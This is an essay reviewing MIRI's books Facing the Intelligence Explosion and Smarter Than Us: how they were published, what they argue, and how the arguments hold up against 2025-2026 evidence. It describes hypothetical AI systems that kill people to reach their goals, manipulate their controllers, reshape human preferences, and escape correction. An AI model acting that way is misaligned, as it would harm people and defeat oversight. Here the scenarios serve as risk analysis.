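# MIRI's two popular books on AI risk: Facing the Intelligence Explosion (2013) and Smarter Than Us (2014)

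## Why did MIRI publish two popular books while cutting its outreach?

*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* and *Smarter Than Us* are short ebooks about the risk from machines more intelligent than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published both for readers new to the subject. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the first. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, wrote the second at MIRI's request. The books appeared in April 2013 and February 2014, while MIRI was deliberately cutting its public outreach and turning itself into a mathematics research group.

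The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he wrote, and human intelligence would soon be far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, opened the 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and noted that many people had since questioned it. The product of such an explosion is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect much more capable than any human across almost all domains.

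### The institute and the two authors

Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, "singularity" being a common name for the intelligence explosion. Until 2004 he was the only person in it. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, and this continued until early 2013, according to the research instalment of MIRI's self-assessment, *2013 in Review*. Much of this outreach ran through LessWrong, a community website about clear reasoning, and the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute founded in 2006. According to MIRI's page about the *Singularity Summit*, the conference regularly drew more than 800 people, and its speakers included the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers.

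Muehlhauser came to the institute through LessWrong. According to Muehlhauser's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, a colleague had to talk the future director into applying even for an unpaid fellowship. Nine months after first contact with the institute, Muehlhauser was running it. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the directorship from 2011 to 2015.

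Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed and that closed in 2024. MIRI's page for his book *Smarter Than Us* (2014) lists his research interests as formal decision theory, the risks and possibilities of AI, and the long-term prospects of intelligent life, including how hard they are to predict. The two institutes had close ties. Armstrong had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory in 2010 and had written a paper on AI forecasts with MIRI's Kaj Sotala in 2012.

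### The sale of the Summit

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation in Mountain View, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name, since the similarity between the two had long caused confusion. The following January, MIRI (2013) explained its new name. It had chosen one as bland as those of university departments because its market research had found scientists who would feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or partisan-sounding name.

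At about the same time, the institute also handed over its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. This training had been one of its main activities, on the theory that the public could not think clearly about superintelligence without it. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser told supporters that after twelve years spent largely on building a movement, it was time to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". By his account, the movement had done its job because it now included people the institute could hire as researchers if it found the money. Most of the proceeds from the Summit went into a separate fund for a future research team rather than towards running costs.

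The new website followed at the end of February. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) presented the redesign as a sign of the same shift from movement-building to technical research.

All this happened before MIRI published its reasons for doing less outreach. The outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* dates the provisional decision to mid-2012, when MIRI entered negotiations over the Summit, and adds that MIRI would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through. The cutback was therefore due in good part to a buyer's offer. MIRI's later arguments were reasons not to replace the conference after selling it.

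### The strategy of April 2013

Those arguments appeared on 13 April 2013 in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) had decided to put less effort into public outreach and to shift its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for an AI that improves itself while reliably keeping humane goals.

MIRI gave two reasons for cutting its outreach. It doubted that more outreach would add much to what it had already done, and other groups with advantages that MIRI lacked had begun doing outreach too. FHI at Oxford had stepped up its efforts, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to do the same. Both had the prestige of an elite university, and the Cambridge centre had drawn wide press coverage in November 2012.

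Neither reason was a finding that outreach fails. MIRI doubted the marginal value of outreach but offered no measurements in the post. The point about prestige concerns who should speak, and it applies less to a book by an Oxford researcher than to one by MIRI's own director.

The strategy's plans for expository research were more directly relevant to books. MIRI used this term for writing that clearly explains what specialists already know but have left in conversations, mailing lists and scattered drafts. It judged its past expository work highly useful. Thousands of visitors to its website had read the papers, and staff sent them to dozens of personal contacts every month. MIRI was less sure about producing more. Some explanations already existed, Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had a survey of proposals for handling AI risk on the way, and Bostrom was finishing a scholarly book on machine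 superintelligence, which Oxford University Press published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. MIRI therefore planned to invest little in new exposition in 2013.

MIRI nevertheless helped with Bostrom's book. Its staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts during 2013, according to MIRI's review of that year's strategic and expository work, and it planned to promote the book and write a reading guide.

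MIRI wanted to fund mathematical research. It divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophical ones, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, and mathematical ones, which a trained outsider could pick up quickly. Its standard example of a mathematical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acts only on what it can prove would then have trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way, and a self-improving AI has to approve successors repeatedly.

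A mathematician could enjoy working on such a problem without accepting any of MIRI's views about the future, whereas essays on AI strategy rest on several assumptions that other academics may reject. As an early sign that this worked, MIRI reported that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

That result came from a one-week workshop in November 2012 with four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz. They had met mainly to test how large a team should be and whether they could make any progress on the problem. They left with a probabilistic logic that gets around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI hoped this might lead to a way past the Löbian obstacle. A second workshop, with 12 participants, was under way when the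 strategy post appeared. It lasted three weeks, though only five people stayed throughout.

MIRI expected the year's remaining workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. It preferred workshops to hiring because it could cheaply try several formats and many researchers before committing to a salary. The four that followed in 2013 were mostly larger than planned, with 8, 11, 11 and 13 participants. FHI hosted one of them in Oxford.

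MIRI's budget shows that it was short of staff time. A week of mathematics cost about as much as a modest advertisement, but at the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time employees, with four in operations and only Yudkowsky in research. Any book competed with other work for the operations staff's time.

### *Facing the Singularity* becomes an ebook

MIRI announced the release of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* on 13 April 2013, the same day it published the strategy post, according to its blog archive. The timing makes sense because Muehlhauser had begun the book almost a year and a half earlier, as a series of web pages called *Facing the Singularity*. The LessWrong archive shows that the series' discussion thread opened on 26 November 2011.

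Comments on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* discussion page show how the book developed. Muehlhauser posted the chapters one at a time. The preface has a web address dated 2011, and later chapters, such as "Engineering Utopia", have addresses dated 2012. He withdrew the chapter on the intelligence explosion soon after posting it because he was unhappy with it, and promised to rewrite it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, suggested a change to the definition of intelligence, which Muehlhauser thought fair but left out because it broke the flow. Readers reported misprints and dead links, including one on page 75 of the PDF, so the book is at least 75 pages long.

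The book kept its old title for as long, or nearly as long, as the institute kept its old name. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography of the head of the "Singularity Institute", lists the work as *Facing The Singularity*. In a Reddit Q&A, Muehlhauser, who still had that job title, already called it an ebook and mentioned paying an artist for a better cover. The new title dropped the word "Singularity", as the institute's new name had. One reader objected that the book was an emotional piece of writing, which opened with a personal story and ended with a utopia, and that "intelligence explosion" had none of the pull of "singularity".

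By April 2013, little remained except the packaging. MIRI's few-line announcement, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013), offered the book as MOBI, EPUB and PDF files without copy protection, and through the Amazon and Apple stores. Readers could pay what they wanted for the download, including nothing. The download page suggested $2.99, with all proceeds going to MIRI's research. Volunteers translated the web version into French and German.

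Later that year MIRI republished another old text as an ebook. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected an argument that the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had had on a blog years before. In its review of 2013, MIRI listed both books as ebooks of "previously-written content" and described them as inexpensive to produce.

### Armstrong's primer waits for staff time

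*Smarter Than Us* is harder to explain, because MIRI commissioned it rather than producing it as a by-product of other work, and the April 2013 strategy advised against commissioning this kind of exposition. The timing mostly resolves this, since Armstrong wrote the book in late 2012, when the Summit deal was only just closing and the new strategy did not yet exist. Afterwards, MIRI only had to decide whether to release a finished manuscript.

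MIRI took more than a year to publish the finished text of *Smarter Than Us*. It said in its review that it "just didn't have staff time" to turn the text into an ebook. An organisation that still put popular writing first would probably not have left a complete introduction to its subject unpublished throughout 2013, so the delay is fair evidence that the cutback was real.

In the same passage, MIRI said it expected to keep scaling back "direct" outreach, meaning attempts to put its mission in front of people, and named *Smarter Than Us* as one of probably two major exceptions. The other would be something about *Transcendence*, a forthcoming film about AI that MIRI saw as a rare chance to bring readers to its writings. MIRI did not count its plans for Bostrom's book as a third exception because it classed promoting a scholarly monograph as outreach to researchers.

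The manuscript's working title was "AI-Risk Primer", and MIRI asked LessWrong for something catchier in *Help us name a short primer on AI risk!* *Please vote for a title for an upcoming book* then announced a survey on a shortlist of titles, which went to LessWrong readers and to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. "Our Fragile Future" was one of the losing titles. One commenter warned against any title that advertised danger, because people who did not know MIRI would mistake the book for a protest against technology, and a subtitle would be too short to correct them.

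MIRI released *Smarter Than Us* on 17 February 2014. The announcement, *New eBook*, introduced the author in its first sentence as "Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong", so the book borrowed some of the prestige that MIRI had said it could not match. Like Muehlhauser's book, it came in three file formats at a suggested price of $2.99, with no minimum. The whole text was also free to read on its own website. The Apple store lists the book at 51 pages. A Creative Commons licence (Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 3.0) let anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credited the source and passed on the same terms. Armstrong confirmed to LessWrong readers that the aim was mostly to spread the book free of charge.

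MIRI meant to spend little effort on Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, as the release thread, *"Smarter than us" is out!*, made plain. Readers asked for a paperback because print carries more credibility, and one offered to find a volunteer to typeset it. The person running MIRI replied that finding the right printing service would take several hours, that the staff had better uses for the time, and that this was about the twentieth most important decision of that week. He or she added that anyone who wanted a hardback could wait a few months for *Superintelligence*, which would have the word "Oxford" on it. A paperback did eventually come out, and a bookseller's entry describes it as a 62-page edition from May 2014.

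## What does Facing the Intelligence Explosion argue, and how well does it hold up?

Muehlhauser's book makes one argument in fifteen short chapters. At the top of the table of contents, he states his conclusion that machines will surpass human intelligence this century, that this will be the most important event in history, and that nothing people do will matter more than handling it wisely. The book hardly discusses AI until chapter six. The earlier chapters cover Muehlhauser's own history, how people should reason, and how badly they usually do it.

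### The charge of fanaticism

In *My Own Story*, the preface of the web version, Muehlhauser describes how he came to the subject. He grew up an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a popular blog called Common Sense Atheism. Wondering how he could have been so sure of things that were false, he found LessWrong in about mid-2010, where he read Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine. It seemed to him plainly true and already implied by his existing beliefs. He looked for counterarguments for a week, then spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. Soon afterwards he quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

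Muehlhauser then imagines a hostile reader arguing that he grew up expecting the return of Christ, lost his sense of epic purpose along with his faith, and found a replacement in the coming superintelligence. He answers that this is a claim about his psychology and doesn't change the evidence, though he grants that an author's psychology is some evidence about how far to trust him. He also thinks the account is only partly accurate. He admits a taste for the epic, but does not remember feeling that the end was near. He also cites his reputation for changing his mind, which led readers of his blog to follow him to LessWrong and helped persuade the institute to make him its director.

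The first answer is the best, and it is enough if the arguments in the later chapters are sound. The appeal to reputation is weak because the people he cites had already chosen to follow or hire him. A week is also a short time to look for objections to a claim about what would be the most important event in history.

Some LessWrong readers saw the danger of bringing up religion while the series was still being published. One advised against mixing the subject with religion, and another added that "it's like a religion" was already the most common criticism of it. A third feared that newcomers would think Muehlhauser had swapped one faith for another. But at least one reader found it reassuring that he had raised the problem himself. The likeness to a religion may explain why the idea attracts some people, but it doesn't affect whether machines can improve themselves.

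### Why a book about AI begins with rationality

Muehlhauser writes in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* that his understanding of rationality is the main reason he takes machine superintelligence seriously. He means the laws of logic, probability and decision theory, together with psychologists' findings on how people break them. He counts thinking as rational if it reliably produces true beliefs and achieves one's goals, and that can include intuition. *Why Spock is Not Rational* argues that the *Star Trek* officer, who expects emotional aliens to behave logically, is a caricature of rationality. Muehlhauser wants readers to agree on the rules of reasoning first, because otherwise a dispute about AI will turn out to be a dispute about how we know things.

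*The Laws of Thought* sets out the rules. A probability measures how likely a claim is, given everything else one believes, and Bayes' theorem fixes how far new evidence should move it. Decision theory adds a number for how much one wants each outcome, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

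In Muehlhauser's example, a parent with an injured leg considers sending a young daughter across a freeway for ice cream. Getting the ice cream is worth 40 units and has a 60% chance of happening, while the daughter's death is worth −274,000 and has a 5% chance. The expected value is 24 − 13,700 = −13,676, so the parent doesn't send her.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few simple axioms must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Muehlhauser uses this result first as advice to the reader and later to describe how a flawless AI would behave. The second use needs more support than he gives it, because the theorem covers agents whose preferences are already consistent. Engineers might build a very capable machine with inconsistent preferences or no lasting goals.

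The next two chapters are about human error. In the best-known experiment in *The Crazy Robot's Rebellion*, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Not Built to Think About AI* applies such findings to AI. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed sixteen times as many. People know superhuman AIs only from fiction, so they picture the *Terminator* films, in which humans have a fighting chance. Muehlhauser thinks the reality would be worse. An AI with almost any goal, whether proving a theorem or producing oil, could use the atoms people are made of and would expect people to resist,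 so it would have reason to kill them quickly.

The warning about films is sound, but the psychology also counts against Muehlhauser's own story. Linda's case shows that a story becomes less probable with every claim added to it. Muehlhauser applies this to happy endings, which he says need several things to go right, whereas disaster can come about in many ways. But his disaster also requires that AI arrive, far outstrip people, improve itself quickly, have the wrong goals and escape correction. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all five would be about 33%. That would still be alarming, but far less certain than Muehlhauser makes disaster sound on the opening page. He also recommends the habit of asking why one's first judgement might be wrong, yet no chapter gives the best case against an intelligence explosion.

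### What intelligence is, and how much of it there could be

The argument about machines starts with a definition. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Muehlhauser takes over a formula that the AI researcher Shane Legg distilled from 71 existing definitions: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then notices a problem. A gift of ten billion dollars would help him achieve far more goals without making him any cleverer. So he divides:

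intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

"Optimisation power" is the ability to steer the world towards one's goals across many kinds of task. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can build either after watching them.

The division makes sense for comparing minds, but it makes less sense for judging danger, which depends on what a machine can do in total. A wasteful program on enormous hardware could be as dangerous as an efficient one on a laptop. The ratio also has no unit, so nobody can say what doubling it would mean.

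*Superstition in Retreat* argues that human-level AI must come if science continues, because intelligence is a kind of information processing and brains are not the only things that process information. Muehlhauser's early example is Adam, a robot that in 2009 formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. *Plenty of Room Above Us* then gives reasons why AI could surpass human intelligence. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. A computer can be as large as a building, since no skull limits its size. Programs can also be copied and edited in ways that brains cannot.

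These points establish that much greater intelligence is physically possible, which few critics deny, but they give little indication of how hard it is to reach. Some details are also outdated. Muehlhauser expected machines built from the ground up on approximately ideal Bayesian reasoning, but today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of data and whose workings are hard to interpret.

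Two short chapters prepare the reader for bad news. *Don't Flinch Away* tells of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who held out on a Philippine island until 1974 because he could not accept that the war was lost. Muehlhauser advises readers to imagine that an unwelcome belief is true, and plan what they would do then, before weighing the evidence for it. In *No God to Save Us*, he says that before he lost his faith he thought God would prevent human extinction, and he suspects that other people put the same trust in democracy or technology. Nothing in physics guarantees that humanity will survive. The lack of a guarantee removes one reason for confidence, but it is not evidence that extinction is likely.

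### The bicycle and the burning building

*Value is Complex and Fragile* explains why a superintelligence would probably want the wrong things. Muehlhauser's friend Niel asked a virtual assistant in India to find him a bicycle he could buy that day. She sent him bicycles for sale all over the world. He told her it had to be in Oxford, and she sent a long list of mostly expensive ones. He asked for something cheap and got children's bicycles. He asked for a cheap one that would fit a grown man and got bicycles in need of repair.

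Each of Niel's corrections ruled out one misreading but left the others possible. Any request leaves far more unsaid than it states, and people normally fill the gaps with common sense. Muehlhauser argues that a mind that did not evolve alongside ours would lack this common sense. The bicycle example doesn't support that claim, because the assistant was human. She shared Niel's evolved psychology and presumably lacked local knowledge or interest in the job. Her misreadings also did no harm, because Niel could look at each list and ask again. Critics also reply that a clever enough AI would know what Niel meant, an objection that also applies to Armstrong's book.

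Muehlhauser uses one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments to explain the danger. An Outcome Pump is a mindless device that makes chosen outcomes more probable. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the pump to get her out. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. You rewind time and forbid explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts, you specify that she must be sitting unharmed in the chair beside you. One fireman brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries. Muehlhauser concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human value system.

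He argues that human values are complex, meaning that no simple principle, such as maximising happiness, captures them. He also argues that they are fragile, because losing any one of several values would make the future worthless even if an AI kept all the others. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind might have the feelings of love and discovery without loving or discovering anything.

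The case that human values are complex is strong, and it is supported by how often moral philosophers have found holes in one another's principles. The claim that those values are fragile, so that leaving one out ruins everything, holds only if the machine can reshape the whole future and nobody can revise its goals afterwards. In an ordinary program, or in Niel's assistant, the same omission is a nuisance.

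*Intelligence Explosion* argues that a machine would gain the required power by improving itself. Muehlhauser asks the reader to view the history of life from outside. Evolution worked slowly and blindly for billions of years, then produced an ape that shares 99% of its coding DNA with chimpanzees but can farm, write and build spacecraft. He reasons that if a small, accidental change to a brain did this, deliberate redesign should do more. A machine that understood its own workings could redesign itself, and the improved version could do it better still. People would then be in the position of the chimpanzees, and their future would depend on the machine's goals.

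### Differential intellectual progress

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser compares humanity to a boulder balanced on a mountain top. It will roll down one side or the other. One side is an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, which leads to extinction, and the other is a controlled one, which could turn the world to good ends. He mentions a third possible outcome, a permanent world dictatorship that halts science, but thinks it unlikely.

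His remedy is "differential intellectual progress", which means putting progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. What matters is the order of arrival. Research on making AI safe has to finish before research on making it powerful produces a superhuman machine, and he believed that the second was pulling ahead. The safety problems he lists are these:

- An AI that considers rewriting its own way of deciding needs grounds for trusting the result. Löb's theorem stands in the way, as it did at MIRI's workshops.
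- An AI's goals refer to things in its picture of the world. When a better picture replaces the old one, those things may no longer exist in it, and the goals lose their meaning.
- Nobody knows how to derive a suitable utility function from what people want. One alternative is to let people reflect on their values for a very long time, perhaps as software copies of human brains.
- AI may arrive before anyone settles what is good, so it may need a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Muehlhauser mentions Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which rival moral theories have delegates.

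The idea assumes that people can tell the two kinds of research apart, and the third problem shows how hard that can be. Muehlhauser points out that work on copying brains might first give someone the means to build a dangerous AI modelled on the brain. He advises readers to give money to groups such as MIRI and FHI, and to persuade researchers, philanthropists and other influential people to take the risk seriously.

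The final chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, describes the future that superintelligence could bring if it goes well. A superintelligence could change the biology that causes pain and ageing. Tiny factories could assemble food and houses atom by atom, and people could live whole lifetimes in simulated worlds such as Pandora from the film *Avatar*. Muehlhauser presents all this as a minimum and expects the real outcome to be quite different. The chapter is the weakest in the book. He attributes poverty largely to poor allocation of resources but proposes to cure it with abundance, which would not by itself improve the allocation. The promise of life without pain or death is also what the imagined critic in the first chapter would have predicted.

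### Would human-level AI lead to an explosion?

Most of the danger depends on the self-improvement step, and Muehlhauser argues for it mainly by analogy. He admits that self-improvement can fail. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb. It made some useful revisions, used those to make a few more, and then stalled. Muehlhauser answers, in a passage he takes from Yudkowsky, that programmers would keep improving an AI until its own improvements were large enough to set off others.

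Whether this happens depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 points. If each round adds the same 10 points and takes the same time, ability rises without limit, but only at a steady pace. An explosion needs rounds that add increasing amounts or take less and less time. It relies on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the machines one can design. Muehlhauser doesn't estimate this relationship, and his definition of intelligence provides no scale for doing so.

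Hanson accepts that growth could be rapid but doubts that one project could race ahead of everybody else. The utopia chapter quotes his observation that the world economy doubled nine times in the age of hunting and gathering, seven in the age of farming and ten so far in the age of industry, so another speed-up may be due. In the debate that MIRI republished, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over an imaginary firm called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. Hanson pointed out that economies are full of such loops and that most soon lose momentum. In his view, progress comes from many contributors who build on each other's work, and a small firm would have to out-invent all of them together.

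Muehlhauser came to rate this criticism highly. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which a small team finds one big improvement to its AI and quickly surpasses the rest of the world.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the reply from a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A machine that improves itself also "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Tools have improved for thousands of years while the brains that design them have stayed much the same. Vinding answers with the software engineer Ramez Naam's point that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it.

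The reply does identify something new. If machines could do the designing, the slowest part of the process would no longer be fixed, and progress could speed up a great deal. But it doesn't show that the gains would stay inside one machine. Muehlhauser's own history of the human ape suggests otherwise, since it runs through crops, trade, writing and specialised work, which took many people and thousands of years. His argument therefore supports fast progress better than it supports a single runaway AI. He insists that the first superhuman AI must be safe because there may be no second chance. But if many AIs improved side by side, people might see some fail and have time to respond.

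### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The most developed recent version of the argument doesn't depend on a single machine. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold, so the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI's total research effort matches that of humans, the combined effort would therefore surge. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

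MacAskill and Moorhouse think training runs can grow perhaps 10,000-fold before they run into power shortages and other constraints. They expect fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less than mathematics. They also reject the idea, found in Muehlhauser's account of the race, that the outcome depends entirely on whether people can control AI. A controlled superintelligence could still help a small group seize power, for example, or spread new weapons around the world. Their whole forecast depends on AI first becoming able to replace human researchers.

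That condition is close to being met on the engineering side of AI research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time. Measured by how long they take a skilled human, these tasks grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that AI can now automate a major component of AI development.

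There is less evidence that AI systems can come up with the ideas themselves. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People have made deep contributions to it, including a new training method called Muon, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems have helped with four recent improvements. In a separate task, an AI method made a piece of low-level code over 15% better than the best human versions, though experts judged that it had carried out a familiar strategy unusually well.

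*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a 2026 test that directly addressed the question of ideas. AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Two papers are a small sample of a fast-moving field, and the test measured particular models rather than a limit on AI. For now, the results fit the stage before the explosion in Muehlhauser's account, when improving AI still takes human work. Google DeepMind reports in its documentation that Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch (2026) estimated about a 30% chance that the company will report crossing such a level by the end of 2027.

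## What does Smarter Than Us argue, and how well does it hold up?

Muehlhauser spends five chapters preparing the reader to think about machines, but Armstrong opens *Smarter Than Us* with a short story in which an AI running on a laptop outwits a Terminator, the killer robot of the films. The rest of the book's eleven chapters explain why we should worry about the AI rather than the robot.

Armstrong's thesis, as it appears in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, is that human-level AIs are plausible, that they could become extremely powerful, that programming them safely means solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and that present expertise falls far short of the task. When a LessWrong reader asked in *"Smarter than us" is out!* what regulars would get from the book, he said they would get the usual arguments in a concise form, plus the Terminator story.

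Some people found even 50 pages too long, and Armstrong soon wrote a two-page version to hand to journalists, *AI risk, executive summary*. It makes much the same case in seven bullet points and ten paragraphs. Its opening, on how little the real danger resembles the Terminator, reappeared almost word for word that August in The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*.

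### From intelligence to power

Armstrong thinks a Terminator frightens people because it resembles the predators their ancestors met on the savanna. He calls it "nothing but an armed and armored bear", and people dealt with bears long ago by being clever. Like Muehlhauser, he points to chimpanzees, whose brains are not much smaller than human ones. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees have simple wooden tools, while several billion people have heavy industry. Many species now survive only if people decide to preserve them. Armstrong asks whether a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees would dominate people as thoroughly.

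One reader of the *AI risk, executive summary* replied that this was the plot of the *Terminator* films. The robots in the films fight for the main enemy, Skynet, an AI that turns on its makers, so the contrast with Hollywood applies only to the robots and not to the whole story.

The chimpanzee comparison suggests that intelligence can bring power but doesn't show how a computer would get it. Armstrong adds three arguments to fill that gap. First, machines that reach human level at a task tend to pass it quickly, as they did in long division and chess, because they don't tire and their hardware keeps improving. Second, an AI made of software could copy itself, train each copy in a different skill and link them into a committee with the equivalents of Edison, Plato and Einstein. Third, modern society gives such a machine many ways to gain power. It could get rich on the stock market, advise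 everybody on earth through a personal assistant, run economies that then come to depend on it, or break into most of the world's computers.

From this Armstrong draws his boldest claim, that an AI with superhuman ability in any one of three areas (social, technological or economic) would "quite likely" come to dominate the world. He adds that an AI that reached human level in one of them would "likely" soon become superhuman. In the passage on Goodreads, he concludes that we can assume AIs or "AI-empowered humans" will dominate the world once a computer has even one of these skills. He states this conclusion as certain, though he called both steps leading to it only likely. A reader of the summary noticed similar overstatement there and advised Armstrong to replace "would" with "might", which was all the argument needed. Armstrong said he might make that change.

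The first of the three supports has held up well. In 2014, a reader discussing the summary looked up recent Go games in which a top professional gave two computers a four-stone head start, beating one and losing to the other. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without a head start.

The step from skill to dominance is much weaker. Another reader tried to picture the routes to power and kept thinking of people, such as a Wall Street banker, a lobbyist, the head of the Federal Reserve or an anonymous hacker. Societies already handle such people through ordinary means. A third pointed out that the Soviet leaders were not geniuses but had little trouble controlling world-class physicists. Armstrong could answer that an AI, unlike a banker, could make a million copies of itself. But those copies would still face banks, governments and rival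 AIs with copies of their own, and the doubt about a single runaway machine applies to him as much as to Muehlhauser. His phrase about AI-empowered humans allows for a different outcome, in which people who own the machines dominate people who don't, and this could happen even if the machines didn't have bad goals.

### The spam filter

A powerful machine would do no harm if it had the right goals. But Armstrong argues that most goals become dangerous once whoever has them is powerful enough. His best example is a spam filter that becomes intelligent. Its job is to reduce the spam people receive, which it could do by having all the spammers killed, shutting down the internet or killing everybody.

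Some invented numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose 1,000 people each get 10 spam messages a day. Let A be the set of actions open to the filter and N(a) the number of spam messages that still get through after action a. The filter follows one rule:

choose the a in A with the smallest N(a)

A weak filter can only sort mail. If its best method catches 99% of the spam, N is 100 and the users are satisfied. A powerful filter has the same goal and follows the same rule, but A now also includes shutting down the internet and killing the users, both of which reduce N to 0. The added power lets the filter reach solutions that its programmers never thought to exclude.

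The obvious fix is to count lost mail as well. Let L(a) be the number of genuine messages that fail to arrive, and have the filter minimise N + L. Closing the internet now scores badly because thousands of genuine messages go missing. Killing everybody still gets the best possible score, 0, because nobody is left to send or receive mail. A programmer can forbid that too, but must then anticipate the next harmful solution. People don't have to spell out these exceptions to one another because, as Armstrong puts it, they take a request to filter the spam to include not killing everyone in the world.

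His other example is an AI that tries to raise happiness as measured by surveys. It might publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy.

The arithmetic is sound for a machine that searches through everything it could do in the world and picks whatever scores best. An actual spam filter only labels messages, and a better one labels them more accurately. When Armstrong supposes that the filter "became intelligent", he also turns it into a planner that can act anywhere in the world, and most of the danger in the example comes from that change. His general claim about goals therefore applies to planners with open-ended aims, and its force today depends on how far developers build such systems.

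### Getting it exactly right

Armstrong thinks people are badly suited to writing down what they want. Human brains evolved to understand other humans, and a programming course teaches students, in effect, to speak to an alien mind. Even trained programmers make mistakes. According to the passages on Goodreads, the best human software has about one error in every ten thousand lines, and most has many more.

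At that rate a program of five million lines contains 500 errors. Most of them would crash something or do nothing noticeable. But suppose that each error has a 1 in 500 chance of corrupting the part that fixes what the AI is trying to achieve. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (499/500)^500 ≈ 63%

When ordinary software has a flaw, users complain and the company releases a fix. Armstrong doubts that this would work with a superintelligence, which could predict its controllers' moves and put great effort into manipulating them. He also expects people to hand over more and more decisions, because the machine decides better than they do, until they make only a few themselves. And an AI told to satisfy human preferences would have a reason to change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

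So the goals must be right from the start. The AI would have to be far more moral than a human, because it would hold more power than any human ever has. Armstrong concludes that "we need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy" before anyone can program a safe AI. Like Muehlhauser, he relies on the idea that leaving out one human value could spoil the whole future.

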